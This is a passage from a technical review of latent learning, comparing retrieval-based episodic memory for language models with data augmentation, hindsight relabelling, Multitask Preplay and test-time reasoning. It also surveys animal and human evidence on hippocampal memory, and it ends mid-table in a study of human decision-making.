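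The profile in the last row was a text file of at most 200 lines, which a language model rewrote after each session. It worked because the model had the fact and the question together in its context, without a search. But such a profile would likely include allergies, pets and medicines, while it might not have room for a pharmacy that somebody once walked past. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in context and still did poorly, so the results depend heavily on what the profile contains.

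Bao and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions that depend on a chain of facts. Suppose a user says they take the train whenever their sister visits, and later mentions that she is coming. A question about travel plans resembles the first remark more than the second, but the answer needs both. On questions like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.3% when given all the relevant evidence and 3.7% when given the windows RAW-RAG selected. It scored 48.2% when given the whole conversation, so irrelevant text explains some of the loss but far from all of it.

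### The limits of embedding search

Researchers have found the same weakness in document search. BRIGHT is a benchmark of 1,384 real-world queries in fields such as economics, mathematics and coding. According to *QReason* (2026), a system has to infer how a document bears on the query, for example by recognising which theorem a problem calls for. The best method in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an agent that searches and reads in several steps, averaged 53.4 on BRIGHT, where 100 means a perfect ranking of the top ten documents. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), an agent searched a related benchmark in three rounds. With one strong embedding model, its ranking score rose from 44.1 after the first round to 51.8 after the third. Repeated search therefore helps when the first results contain clues about what to look for next, but the conversations about cats and allergies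 mostly lacked such clues.

There is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d (numbers per vector) an embedding needs to return any possible set of k documents out of n. They required that for every such set, some query scores all its members higher than all other documents by a margin of at least 2γ. With vectors of length 1, the queries for two different sets then have to be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into d dimensions. This gives

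d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

This limit matters more for tasks that need a large, unusual combination of episodes than for tasks that need only one. By the same formula, six dimensions could be enough to return any one document out of a million, so the limit can't explain why a search misses a single note about a cat. The formula gives only a minimum, and real models need far more dimensions.

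Weller and colleagues showed this with a simple task. They wrote 50,000 short documents that list what invented people like, and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. Keyword search, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, was close to perfect. But keyword search's score fell by more than 89% when they replaced the items in a smaller set of documents with synonyms.

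That smaller set had only 46 documents. Vectors fitted directly to the test needed 12 dimensions to represent it, yet embedding models with thousands of dimensions still failed. So their failure also comes from how they turn text into vectors, and one detail in a long list of likes may have too little effect on the vector. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with the 46 documents in its context. This is another case where a model can use a detail in context that a precomputed representation doesn't make accessible.

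### Raw episodes against summaries

A system that stores extracted facts or summaries has to select what to keep before a question is asked. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) calls any such extraction "a bet on future relevance". Extraction is likely to miss latent information, which has no use at the time of storage.

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an assistant to "use type hints everywhere". A summary may record only that the programmer prefers type hints, losing the word "everywhere". In a test with planted details of this kind, a system that summarised old conversation gave the exact answer 14% of the time, while one that retrieved the original wording did so 91% of the time.

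An then compared two kinds of store, using the same search, reranker and answering model for both. One held raw text, and the other held facts that a language model had extracted under eight headings, such as decisions, reminders and personal attributes. Raw text scored 43.9%, against 28.0% for extracted facts, on the harder questions in LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and 67.4% against 45.4% on another, LongMemEval-S. Giving the extracted facts about as much space in the context as the raw text closed little of the gap. Storing the facts alongside the raw text did not detectably lower scores, so the loss came from discarding the raw text.

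Extraction did beat raw storage in one of An's tests, where every planted fact matched one of the extractor's headings and the questions combined several of these facts. The system passed 81% of the questions with the extracted store and about 25% with the equivalent raw store. Extraction seems to work well for information that fits categories someone chose in advance. Of the tests in the comparison, this one comes closest to testing latent details directly, because none of the conversation benchmarks records which details looked unimportant when the system stored them.

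*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three forms of stored memory with three kinds of search on LoCoMo and found a smaller advantage for raw text.

| Stored form | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, with a reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries of sessions | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

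The choice of search method made a difference of 11 to 28 points, and the choice of stored form 8 to 13. (Yuan and colleagues' text instead gives 14 to 23 and 3 to 8.) Raw text beat extracted facts by only 4 to 10 points in their tests, whereas An found a gap of about 25 on the same mix of question types, probably in part because Yuan and colleagues told their extractor to record every meaningful piece of information. An's results suggest that accuracy depends on how much of the original text is kept. Deleting a random fifth of the words in each stored passage lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 35.5%, and deleting four-fifths lowered it to 9.0%.

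Bao and colleagues also report that indexing extracted facts instead of raw windows reduced RAW-RAG's overall score on one benchmark from 48.3% to 28.7%. The largest drop, from 47.7% to 15.4%, was on questions where the model had to learn a task from examples in the history. A fact extractor can easily discard the worked examples that a later task needs.

To test whether better search could make up for such losses, they then used the known evidence to choose the best entries from each system's complete store. This is almost oracle retrieval, but it can't recover information the system never stored. Two systems that keep raw text reached about 57.5%, close to the 61.6% the model achieved with the original passages. Systems that had rewritten the text remained much further behind.

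Summaries are easier to search than raw text. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that a query locates a relevant extracted fact more accurately than a relevant stretch of dialogue, even though the facts lost 14.5% more of the information needed for the answers. A store can be easy to search and still keep that information if its short facts link to the full text. Raw text also did worse when the history didn't contain the answer. An's system correctly declined to answer such questions only 6.5% of the time with raw text and 15.0% with extracted facts, perhaps because raw text more often includes something that looks like an answer.

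### When the episode is already in the context

In ordinary conversation tests, systems fail to find the evidence more often than they fail to use it. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, systems answered 11% to 46% of all questions wrongly because they hadn't retrieved the evidence, depending on the set-up, and 4% to 8% because they misused it. Retrieving more only partly helps. RAW-RAG scored about the same with final selections of 5 to 60 windows, but 14.6 points lower with 120. Extra memories similarly hurt the small transformers with oracle retrieval.

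Using past experience is harder when the useful information is a pattern across episodes. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of simple games that share a hidden regularity. In one game, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. It plays ten rounds, and the target is always one of the same three numbers. All earlier rounds stay in the context, so the model doesn't need to search for them.

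Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started later rounds with a fresh binary search instead of trying the earlier targets. In a version with a larger range, Gemini noted that all previous targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but still guessed 5,365 first. Newer, stronger models may do better, but the result shows that putting past episodes into the context doesn't guarantee that a model will use them.

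Practice helped a small language model use its earlier experience. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of games, so that it received more reward if it used early rounds to do better in later ones. Its total reward in the number game rose from 2.23 to 5.78, compared with 3.36 after training on single rounds. To find out why, they let one model play the first rounds and another take over with the same history. Most of the advantage came from using the history better, and less from collecting more informative experience. Models trained on several games also received 14% more reward on average than the untrained model in a game they had never practised. This fits the finding that small transformers need practice at using context before retrieval can help them much.

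### Costs in context and computation

Storing raw text is fast, but answering questions from it costs more. Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of nearly a million tokens into several systems. RAW-RAG took 20 minutes to store it, while the slowest system, which uses a language model to reorganise what it stores, took 27 hours. But raw passages are longer than extracted facts, so the answering model has more text to process. In An's comparison, raw text cost 65% more per question. It also produced more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 for raw text and $11.90 for extracted facts.

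One could also skip the search and put the entire history into the context. The histories in LongMemEval-S have about 115,000 tokens, 30 times as many as RAW-RAG's 15 windows. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so it takes about 900 times as much computation. For shorter histories, the extra computation may be worthwhile. LoCoMo conversations have only about 26,000 tokens, and the model in An's experiments answered 59.9% of the harder questions correctly with the full text, 16 percentage points more than with the best retrieved passages. On LongMemEval-S, retrieval scored 67.4% and the full text 60.6%, although the two figures come from different graders.

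## Remedies without episodic memory: added training data, replay and reasoning

Retrieval can miss the relevant episode, and the retrieved text takes up space in the context. Developers can avoid both problems by getting latent information into the weights in a usable form, or by training a model to write out what its weights contain before it answers. Neither method searches past episodes at test time, but the first requires developers to guess in advance what will be useful later, and the second makes the model do extra work on every question.

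### Adding implied facts to the training data

*Data augmentation* adds training examples that state what the original examples only imply. In a simple case, Golovneva and colleagues used a fixed rule to make reversed copies of the training text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a language model write the additions instead. With the documents in its context, the model can write down what they imply, and further training can store these conclusions in the weights.

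The researchers used two kinds of prompt:

- A *local* prompt contains one sentence and a request for rephrasings and inferences from that sentence alone. It includes a worked example in which "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips".
- A *global* prompt contains the whole training set, followed by one document from it and a request for all the consequences of that document in light of the others.

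The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original documents plus these additions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on the original documents alone, and also tested it without fine-tuning but with the documents in its context. All the main tests were multiple choice. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, without showing it the options.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Documents in context | Augmented fine-tuning |
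|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, reversed (3,600 training examples) | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed (100 facts) | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms (69 examples) | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Semantic structure (2,200 documents) | Weakest overall | Moderately better | Often best |

Each celebrity question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored lower because the model always preferred names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. This is what one would expect if training had raised the model's scores for some wrong names but never for the right ones.

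The local prompt demonstrates a reversal, so the added data probably contained many of the facts needed for the reversal tests. These facts were then no longer latent by the formal definition. The results show that a model can write correct reversals and learn them, but not that it has become better at using latent information.

Syllogisms are slightly harder because the model has to combine two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it should conclude that all troff are yomp. Augmentation helped here too, and in the semantic structure data it even improved answers to rephrased questions that needed no inference. When the training data gave only a category's parent, questions about that category remained hard for every method.

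Augmented fine-tuning sometimes beat having the documents in context, which is surprising because the added training data came from in-context inferences. Part of the reason may be that long contexts full of nonsense words are hard to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context performance fell considerably. Fine-tuning may make such words more familiar.

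The way the added sentences are presented also matters. If "zax are shorter than trillips" comes right after "trillips are taller than zax" in the same document, the network can predict it from the context, so the loss on that sentence is small and the weights hardly change. This may be why augmentation worked better when the researchers split the documents into sentences and trained on each one separately. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes made the results worse.

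Augmentation requires computation before the model answers any questions, and the amount can grow quickly. With a global prompt for each of the 2,200 documents, the model has to process 2,200 × 2,200, or 4.84 million, documents in total, although reusing earlier computation can reduce the work. A larger problem is that no list of consequences is complete. To prepare for a user who mentions a cat and later asks about lilies, the augmenting model would have to list lilies among all the things that are dangerous to cats, and work out similar consequences for every other remark the user makes.

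### Reusing a path for another goal

Agents have a similar problem with routes. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues describe an agent told to go to a blue pyramid in a maze. It won't learn the way to a red sphere in the same maze, even if it could have gone there at the time, because nothing in its training pushes the weights to store that route.

However, if the path to the pyramid went through the sphere's location, it is also a successful route to the sphere. *Hindsight relabelling* uses this to create extra training data. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* as a way to learn from failure. They compare it to a hockey player who misses the net on the right but can still learn that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

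The method needs a network that takes the goal as part of its input. This network estimates a value Q(s, a, g), the future reward to expect from taking action a in state s when the goal is g. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves this value towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not where those actions lead. The training program can therefore store each step again with the sphere as g and recalculate the reward.

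Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the agent passes through the sphere's position on step 3 and reaches the pyramid on step 6. With the pyramid as the goal, the values of the six actions approach 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Relabelling adds a second set of values with the sphere as the goal, and these approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three actions. Without relabelling, this path would give the network no example of reaching the sphere.

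Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent must match a target row. A standard algorithm solved it only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved it up to 50 bits, where there are more than 10¹⁵ possible rows and an agent would almost never reach the target by chance. A simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects to a target almost perfectly with relabelling, while the same algorithm failed at all three tasks without it.

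The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode. States picked at random from all of training worked worst, probably because most were far from the agent's path. Relabeling likewise works for a latent goal only if the agent reached it. If the agent only saw the sphere through a doorway, no stored path ends at the sphere, so there is nothing to relabel.

### Practising goals the agent never pursued

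Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, extended the idea to goals that an agent could have reached but didn't. Someone looking for coffee in a new neighbourhood may notice a grocery shop down a side street. Later, they could work out in their head how to get there from the route they took. The algorithm, *Multitask Preplay*, does something similar between episodes:

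1. It replays part of a past path.
2. At each point on the path, it picks other goals that were accessible from there.
3. It simulates going from that point to each of these goals, using a model of how the environment responds to actions. A simulation lasts up to 15 steps in the researchers' mazes.
4. It uses the simulated steps to update the values for both the new goal and the original one.

The algorithm also uses the real path to update values for other known goals, which needs two corrections. The standard update passes rewards back over many steps at once. If the agent turned left for the pyramid but should have turned right for the sphere, what happened after the turn is a poor guide to the value of earlier actions for the sphere. The algorithm therefore stops passing rewards back across that turn and uses the network's estimate instead.

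The other correction deals with actions that the agent never took. The network may overrate such an action, and no real experience would reveal the mistake. Carvalho and colleagues therefore add a penalty, where aₜ is the action the agent actually took and g′ is the other goal:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a, g′) − Q(s, aₜ, g′)

This has the same form as the next-token prediction loss, with values in place of token scores. It lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data relative to the value of the action the agent took.

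In both tests, agents learned to fetch two objects and then had to fetch a third, which was near a training path but not on it. They had practised fetching the same kinds of object in a separate small environment, so only the route was new. One test used a maze in which a shortcut opened after training, and the other used a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The table gives the success rates.

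| Method | Maze with a new shortcut | Minecraft-like game |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the goal as input | 0% | 0% |
| Network that predicts which landmarks it will pass | 7.65% | 0% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 5.56% | 8.22% |
| Multitask Preplay | 97.74% | 97.5% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Multitask Preplay had a perfect simulator of the environment and the other methods in the table had none. In a similar maze, algorithms that used such a simulator to plan a route at test time succeeded about as often as people did. Unlike those algorithms, a Multitask Preplay agent doesn't have to plan when the new goal comes up, because it has already stored the result in its weights.

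A better comparison is with Dyna, an older method that also learns from simulated experience but practises only the current task. Carvalho and colleagues gave both methods the same simulator and number of simulations, then tested them on 10,000 new worlds in the Minecraft-like game. Multitask Preplay did best, and it kept improving with more training worlds after Dyna had levelled off. Multitask Preplay's performance dropped when the researchers removed the tendency of certain objects to appear together, so part of the benefit depends on useful things being near one another.

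People seem to do something similar. In the shortcut maze, they reused a familiar path in 62.8% of trials, even though the new route was shorter. In other mazes, they made their first move faster when they started beside a familiar path than when they started somewhere new, although both routes to the object were the same length. This was true even when they hadn't known during training which object they would have to fetch. The evidence is indirect, because response times don't show what people were simulating.

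Both replay methods make the latent goal explicit in training, as reversed copies do for facts. The agent practises the task in advance, using either its records or a simulation. This works only for goals that the algorithm selects. In these experiments, the agent had a list of all possible goals and a perfect model of the environment. A real agent would have to learn both, and errors in its model would affect the stored values.

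### Why writing first helps a model remember

A language model can also do the extra work after it receives a question, by writing intermediate text before it answers. That text becomes part of its context, which is why writing out the intermediate step helped models with two-hop questions about invented couples.

One of the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that augmentation can sometimes work in this way too. They used only eight examples to teach a model an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions. Adding a remark about the types of function involved improved results only when the remark came before the answer. The model seems to have benefited mainly from writing the remark at test time.

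Large models apparently store many facts they can't readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to that point, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't know directly, with the largest gains for rare facts and reversed questions. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because encoding required only one success and knowing required four.

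The models in this study answered reversed questions less well than direct ones, but did equally well on both when choosing from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recalling reversed facts, not storing them. But a model given a list can recall what it has learned about each option, which is the trained direction, so choosing correctly doesn't show that it has stored the fact in reverse.

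Reasoning before answering can help models with simple factual questions, even though these need no deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons, the first of which is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the phrase helped more than writing it once. But on the harder set, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens, and meaningless text never helped as much as real reasoning.

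The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. A short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right. These facts work much like retrieved documents, but the model supplies them itself and may get them wrong. When the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was considerably more likely to be wrong.

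By default, reasoning models don't retrieve the knowledge in their weights as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they recall facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning can also improve their recall.

### Training a model to search its own weights

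Chaudhry and colleagues applied this to latent information. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

1. **New facts.** They fine-tuned the model on documents about two invented worlds, with 7,140 documents for each. Each world has 350 categories with made-up names, in a simplified version of the semantic structure benchmark.
2. **Examples of reasoning.** Another model wrote out reasoning for ten prompts about the first world. It had the correct answers but had to write as if it were discovering them. The researchers discarded reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned Gemini on the rest.
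3. **Reinforcement learning.** Gemini practised on 974 more prompts about the first world and received reward for correct answers.

The instructions for writing the examples limit how the reasoning may recall facts. While reasoning about France, for example, it may recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in France, because the subject of that sentence is the tower. This limit keeps the examples within what a model with the reversal curse can do, so Gemini learned to work around the curse by recalling facts only in the direction it was trained on. The examples also include occasional mistakes followed by corrections.

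For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the original or augmented documents and also gave them reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone therefore could not explain any advantage of the reasoning model. Each model had to list every correct answer to a question and lost marks for omissions and false answers.

On syllogisms, the reasoning model did nearly as well as a model with all the training documents in its context, and much better than augmentation. It also beat augmentation on reversals that it could work out from several other facts. On *strict* reversals, which can be worked out only from the original fact, augmentation did better in the first world. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is because the added training data included the exact test questions.

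The second world was the more important test, because the models had seen its documents but had no augmentation or practice questions for it. Here augmentation did not measurably improve on ordinary fine-tuning, even on strict reversals. The reasoning model did about as well as in the first world. It beat augmentation on strict reversals too, but still did far worse than the model with the documents in context.

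This comparison somewhat favours reasoning. Augmentation works by changing the data, and nobody had augmented the second world's data, so there was little reason to expect a benefit there. Developers could have augmented the new documents too, though this would have taken extra resources. The two worlds were also closely related, with the same number of levels and branches and the same kinds of question. But the names were new and most categories had different properties, so the model can't have succeeded by remembering answers from its practice. It had learned a search method that also worked on other facts of the same kind.

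### Reversing a fact by guessing and checking

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested the method on the fictional celebrities from the original study of the reversal curse. In one example, the model has to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The training data describes Dominic Mullins as this diver, but his name always comes first, so the model doesn't produce it when given only the description.

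The model's reasoning gets around this by starting from names:

1. It proposes Cassidy Hammond, recalls that he designed a floating city, and rejects him because he isn't a diver.
2. It proposes Tessa Montgomery, recalls a champion hoverboard racer, and rejects this name too.
3. It continues in this way through 20 more people, returning to some of them more than once.
4. It proposes Dominic Mullins, recalls that he is the diver who swam with the Kraken, and finds that this matches the question.
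5. It checks a few more people, including a diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and then answers "Dominic Mullins".

The model checks each name by recalling its description, which is the direction it learned, and comparing that with the description in the question. Both descriptions are in its context, so it can answer the reversed question without having to recall a name from a description.

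The method can't work if the model never proposes the right name, however well it checks the others. After ordinary training, the model may be very unlikely to produce a name that always came first in its sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added 120 training examples in which the model had to output a random celebrity's name. The examples contained no descriptions, so they only made the names available as guesses. In ordinary use, developers would have to know in advance which names might be needed, and there could be millions of them instead of 120.

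Checking can also go wrong. Suppose the right name is the jth one proposed, the model wrongly accepts each earlier name with probability e, and it recognises the right one with probability r. If it stops at the first name it accepts, its chance of success is

r × (1 − e)^(j − 1)

With r = 1 and e = 0.02, the chance is 64% if the right name comes 23rd, as it did here, but only 30% if it comes 61st. Even a small error rate makes long searches unreliable. The reasoning in the example shows signs of such errors, since it names two different people as the author of the same mystery series and two others as the discoverer of the same ancient city.

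Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. The reasoning model did clearly better, and more attempts helped, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low. A model with the documents in its context did much better than either.

### How the remedies compare with retrieval

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that methods like augmentation and preplay use more computation during training to avoid a search at test time. These methods require estimating in advance which tasks will matter. Retrieval can wait until the task is known, so Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other. Training in advance seems to suit implications that are easy to foresee, such as the reverse of a stated fact, because a model can learn them once and then use them without a search. Arbitrary details are harder to prepare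 for, so keeping the original episode is safer. The results in the table come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | When it costs most | What must be settled in advance | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Before and during training | Which implications to write out | Celebrity reversals rose from near zero to about the in-context level | No gain on facts that nobody augmented |
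| Hindsight relabelling | During training | Which states count as goals | Solved a 50-bit puzzle instead of 13 bits | Covers only goals that the agent reached |
| Multitask Preplay | During training | Which other goals to practise | 97.74% success in the shortcut maze | Relied on a perfect simulator and a list of goals |
| Test-time reasoning | At every question | How to search, and which names the model can propose | Syllogisms close to the in-context level | Strict reversals far below the in-context level |
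| Retrieval of whole episodes | At every question | Little, apart from how to index the episodes | Very good on codebooks and simple reversals, with an oracle | Has to find the right episode |

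## Whether episodic memory does this job in animals and people

Lampinen and colleagues took their remedy from research on animal and human memory. According to many theories in that field, the brain stores single experiences in a separate system. Retrieval could help machines even if animals don't use episodic memory for latent learning, but then the biology would be no reason to expect retrieval to help.

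### Two arguments for keeping individual experiences

The best-known of these theories is *complementary learning systems*, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. It holds that the hippocampus records an experience quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly from many experiences. The original argument for this division was based on interference in neural networks. *Episodic Memory and Unrestricted Learning* (Brown, 2023) explains that a network can damage what it already knows if it changes its connections too quickly to fit one new experience. Small changes avoid this, but then the network needs many exposures to learn anything. The brain can provide them by replaying a single experience many times.

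This argument makes the hippocampal store useful mainly for training the cortex, so it doesn't explain why a fully trained network would still need the original episodes. The transformers that failed on the codebooks had trained on thoroughly mixed data, the theory's remedy for interference, and could reproduce every codebook. Lampinen and colleagues instead claim that keeping the original episode lets a system use it later for a purpose nobody foresaw.

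Brown, a philosopher, argues for this second benefit with the example of an animal that collects nectar. To predict the nectar at one spot, the animal doesn't need to remember any particular visit. After visit t, it can update its running average Ȳ with the latest amount Y and forget the rest:

Ȳₜ = ((t − 1) Ȳₜ₋₁ + Yₜ) / t

Suppose that flowers near an animal's nest hold 8 units of nectar in sun and 2 in shade, while distant flowers hold 2 in sun and 8 in shade. If the animal visits all four combinations equally often, its averages for near, far, sun and shade are all 5. Nectar depends on the combination of distance and light, which can't be seen from these averages. To discover this, the animal needs records that keep distance, light and nectar together for each visit, rather than separate lists of the three.

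It would be hard for an animal to track every combination from the start instead, since ten features already form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Brown calls learning that can keep adding new variables and combinations *unrestricted learning*. It requires old data that the learner has not yet averaged, because otherwise the learner would need new experience to test each new hypothesis.

Brown accepts that detailed memories take a lot of resources, and that averages over many events usually predict better than a few remembered cases. He also leaves open whether the brain does this kind of learning unconsciously. His argument shows what a store of episodes would be useful for, but experiments have to establish whether rats and people use one this way.

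### Rats with hippocampal damage

If latent learning requires episodes stored in the hippocampus, rats with hippocampal damage shouldn't benefit from exploring a maze in advance. Kimble and Greene (1968), in *Absence of latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, tested rats with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, rats with damage to the neocortex, and undamaged rats. Some explored a maze and others an open field, then all learned the maze with water as the reward. Exploring the maze first reduced errors in the undamaged rats and those with neocortical damage, but not in the rats with hippocampal damage, although they explored more than normal.

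Means (1969), in *Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, objected that these conditions were unfavourable. The rats had explored for only 20 minutes in total. Rats with hippocampal damage also tend to repeat established responses, so they may have learned wrong turns while exploring. They are also poor at this type of maze. Means used a simple T-maze instead. Half of his rats made 16 runs when they weren't hungry, with food always in the same arm. Closed doors forced them to visit both arms equally often.

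When the rats were later hungry, exposure to the maze helped. Exposed rats with hippocampal damage needed an average of 3.3 free choices before they began to choose reliably, compared with 5.8 for those without exposure. But on the first hungry trial, only 5 of the 11 exposed rats went to the food, which is about chance. Means concluded that most of the benefit came from getting used to the maze. The 11 included the comparison group, rats with only cortical damage, and they had not learned where the food was either. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning the food's location depends on the hippocampus.

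*Further evidence for latent learning in hippocampal-lesioned rats* (1982) reports a better counterexample. Rats with substantial damage to the upper and outer parts of the hippocampus showed significant latent learning of a complex maze, although they ran it poorly overall. The undamaged part of the hippocampus may have been enough, or the rats may have relied on another system. Their behaviour during exploration, such as how often they entered the goal box, helped predict their later test performance.

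Different kinds of latent learning may also depend on different brain regions. In *Lesions of the lateral entorhinal cortex disrupt non-spatial latent learning*, Stouffer and Klein damaged part of the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. The damage impaired non-spatial latent learning but spared spatial latent learning.

Even if hippocampal damage always abolished latent learning, this would not prove that rats recall episodes. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which are active when the animal is in a particular location, and many researchers think the hippocampus holds a map of the animal's surroundings. Losing that map could impair a rat in a maze as much as losing its memories of individual runs.

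### Amnesic patients

People with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, can have severe difficulty forming new memories of events. *Latent Learning in Medial Temporal Amnesia* (Myers, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues, 2000) tested such patients on two tasks. However, the paper uses "latent learning" for any effect of earlier exposure on later learning, and in both tasks exposure slowed later learning.

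In one task, a cartoon magician tries to make a rabbit appear under his hat, and participants predict whether he will succeed. For the first 30 trials, one magic word predicts the rabbit. Some participants see the words on a red or green background that has no relation to the rabbit, while others see them on a grey background. In the next phase, the words no longer matter and one of the colours predicts the rabbit.

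Of the six healthy participants who had seen the irrelevant colours, four made at least 25 errors in this second phase. Five of the six who had seen only grey made five or fewer. Six amnesic patients did about equally well in both conditions, and learned the colour rule better than healthy people who had seen the colours. Myers, Shohamy and colleagues (2003), in *Dissociating medial temporal and basal ganglia memory systems*, found the same in six more amnesic patients. In people with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different learning system, those who had seen the colours learned faster than those who had not.

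In the other task from 2000, participants counted how often they heard a nonsense word, and some also heard bursts of static. Later, each burst signalled that a number on the screen was about to change. Everyone who had not heard the static earlier learned this, but only two of the six healthy participants and two of the six amnesic patients who had heard it did. The patients must have retained something from the first phase. Myers and colleagues suggest that this task depends on tuning out a distraction, whereas the magician task depends on learning how the stimuli are related.

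The magician task is more relevant here because the colours had no use when people first saw them. Its results suggest that the medial temporal lobes register such details, or at least register that the details don't predict anything. But a general impression that colour doesn't matter could slow people down as much as memories of 30 separate trials. Myers and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the patients had forgotten the first phase of the task. These results are therefore weak evidence that people use individual episodes.

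### Decisions about details that matter only later

Nicholas and Mattar tested this directly in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). Their participants were New York University students. The group sizes they list add up to 514 after exclusions, but the abstract gives 535.

In the basic task, a participant sees six pictures, one at a time, each with a number of points to win or lose. The pictures differ in colour and in category, such as animal or food. After 90 seconds of an unrelated memory task, the participant gets offers such as "red" or "animal" and has 7.5 seconds to accept or reject each one. An offer is worth the sum of the points for all pictures that fit it. If a red butterfly was worth +2 and a red chair −1, and nothing else was red, the offer "red" is worth +1. At the end of the round, participants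 list the pictures they remember and the points for each.

There are two ways to do this. One is to keep a running total for every colour and category while viewing the pictures, much like the nectar averages. The other is to remember the individual pictures and add up the relevant points when an offer comes. Nicholas and Mattar looked for two signs of the second strategy:

- People should take longer to decide in rounds where they remember more pictures, because recalling each one takes time.
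- Their choices should follow the points they remember, including mistakes. Someone who has forgotten the red butterfly should tend to refuse "red", even though it is worth taking.

In the first experiment, two groups of 67 and 50 people chose correctly 63.6% and 60.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recalled nearly two-thirds of the pictures. They took longer to respond when they remembered more, but the effect was small, with slopes of 0.05 and 0.07 for the logarithm of response time. Remembered points predicted choices slightly better than true points, but the advantage was less than 1.5 standard errors in both groups. A second experiment with 75 people used pictures with four relevant features instead of two. Performance was about the same, which suggests that people remembered whole pictures rather than a separate list for each feature.

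The third experiment is more convincing because it varied whether people knew in advance if the offers would be about colour or category. They learned this before seeing the pictures in half of the rounds and afterwards in the other half. The table gives results for two groups, of 50 and 84 people. The third row shows, with standard errors, how much better remembered points predicted choices than true points did.

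| Measure | Told before, group A | Told before, group B | Told after, group A | Told after, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 68.5% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| Slope of response time on pictures recalled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
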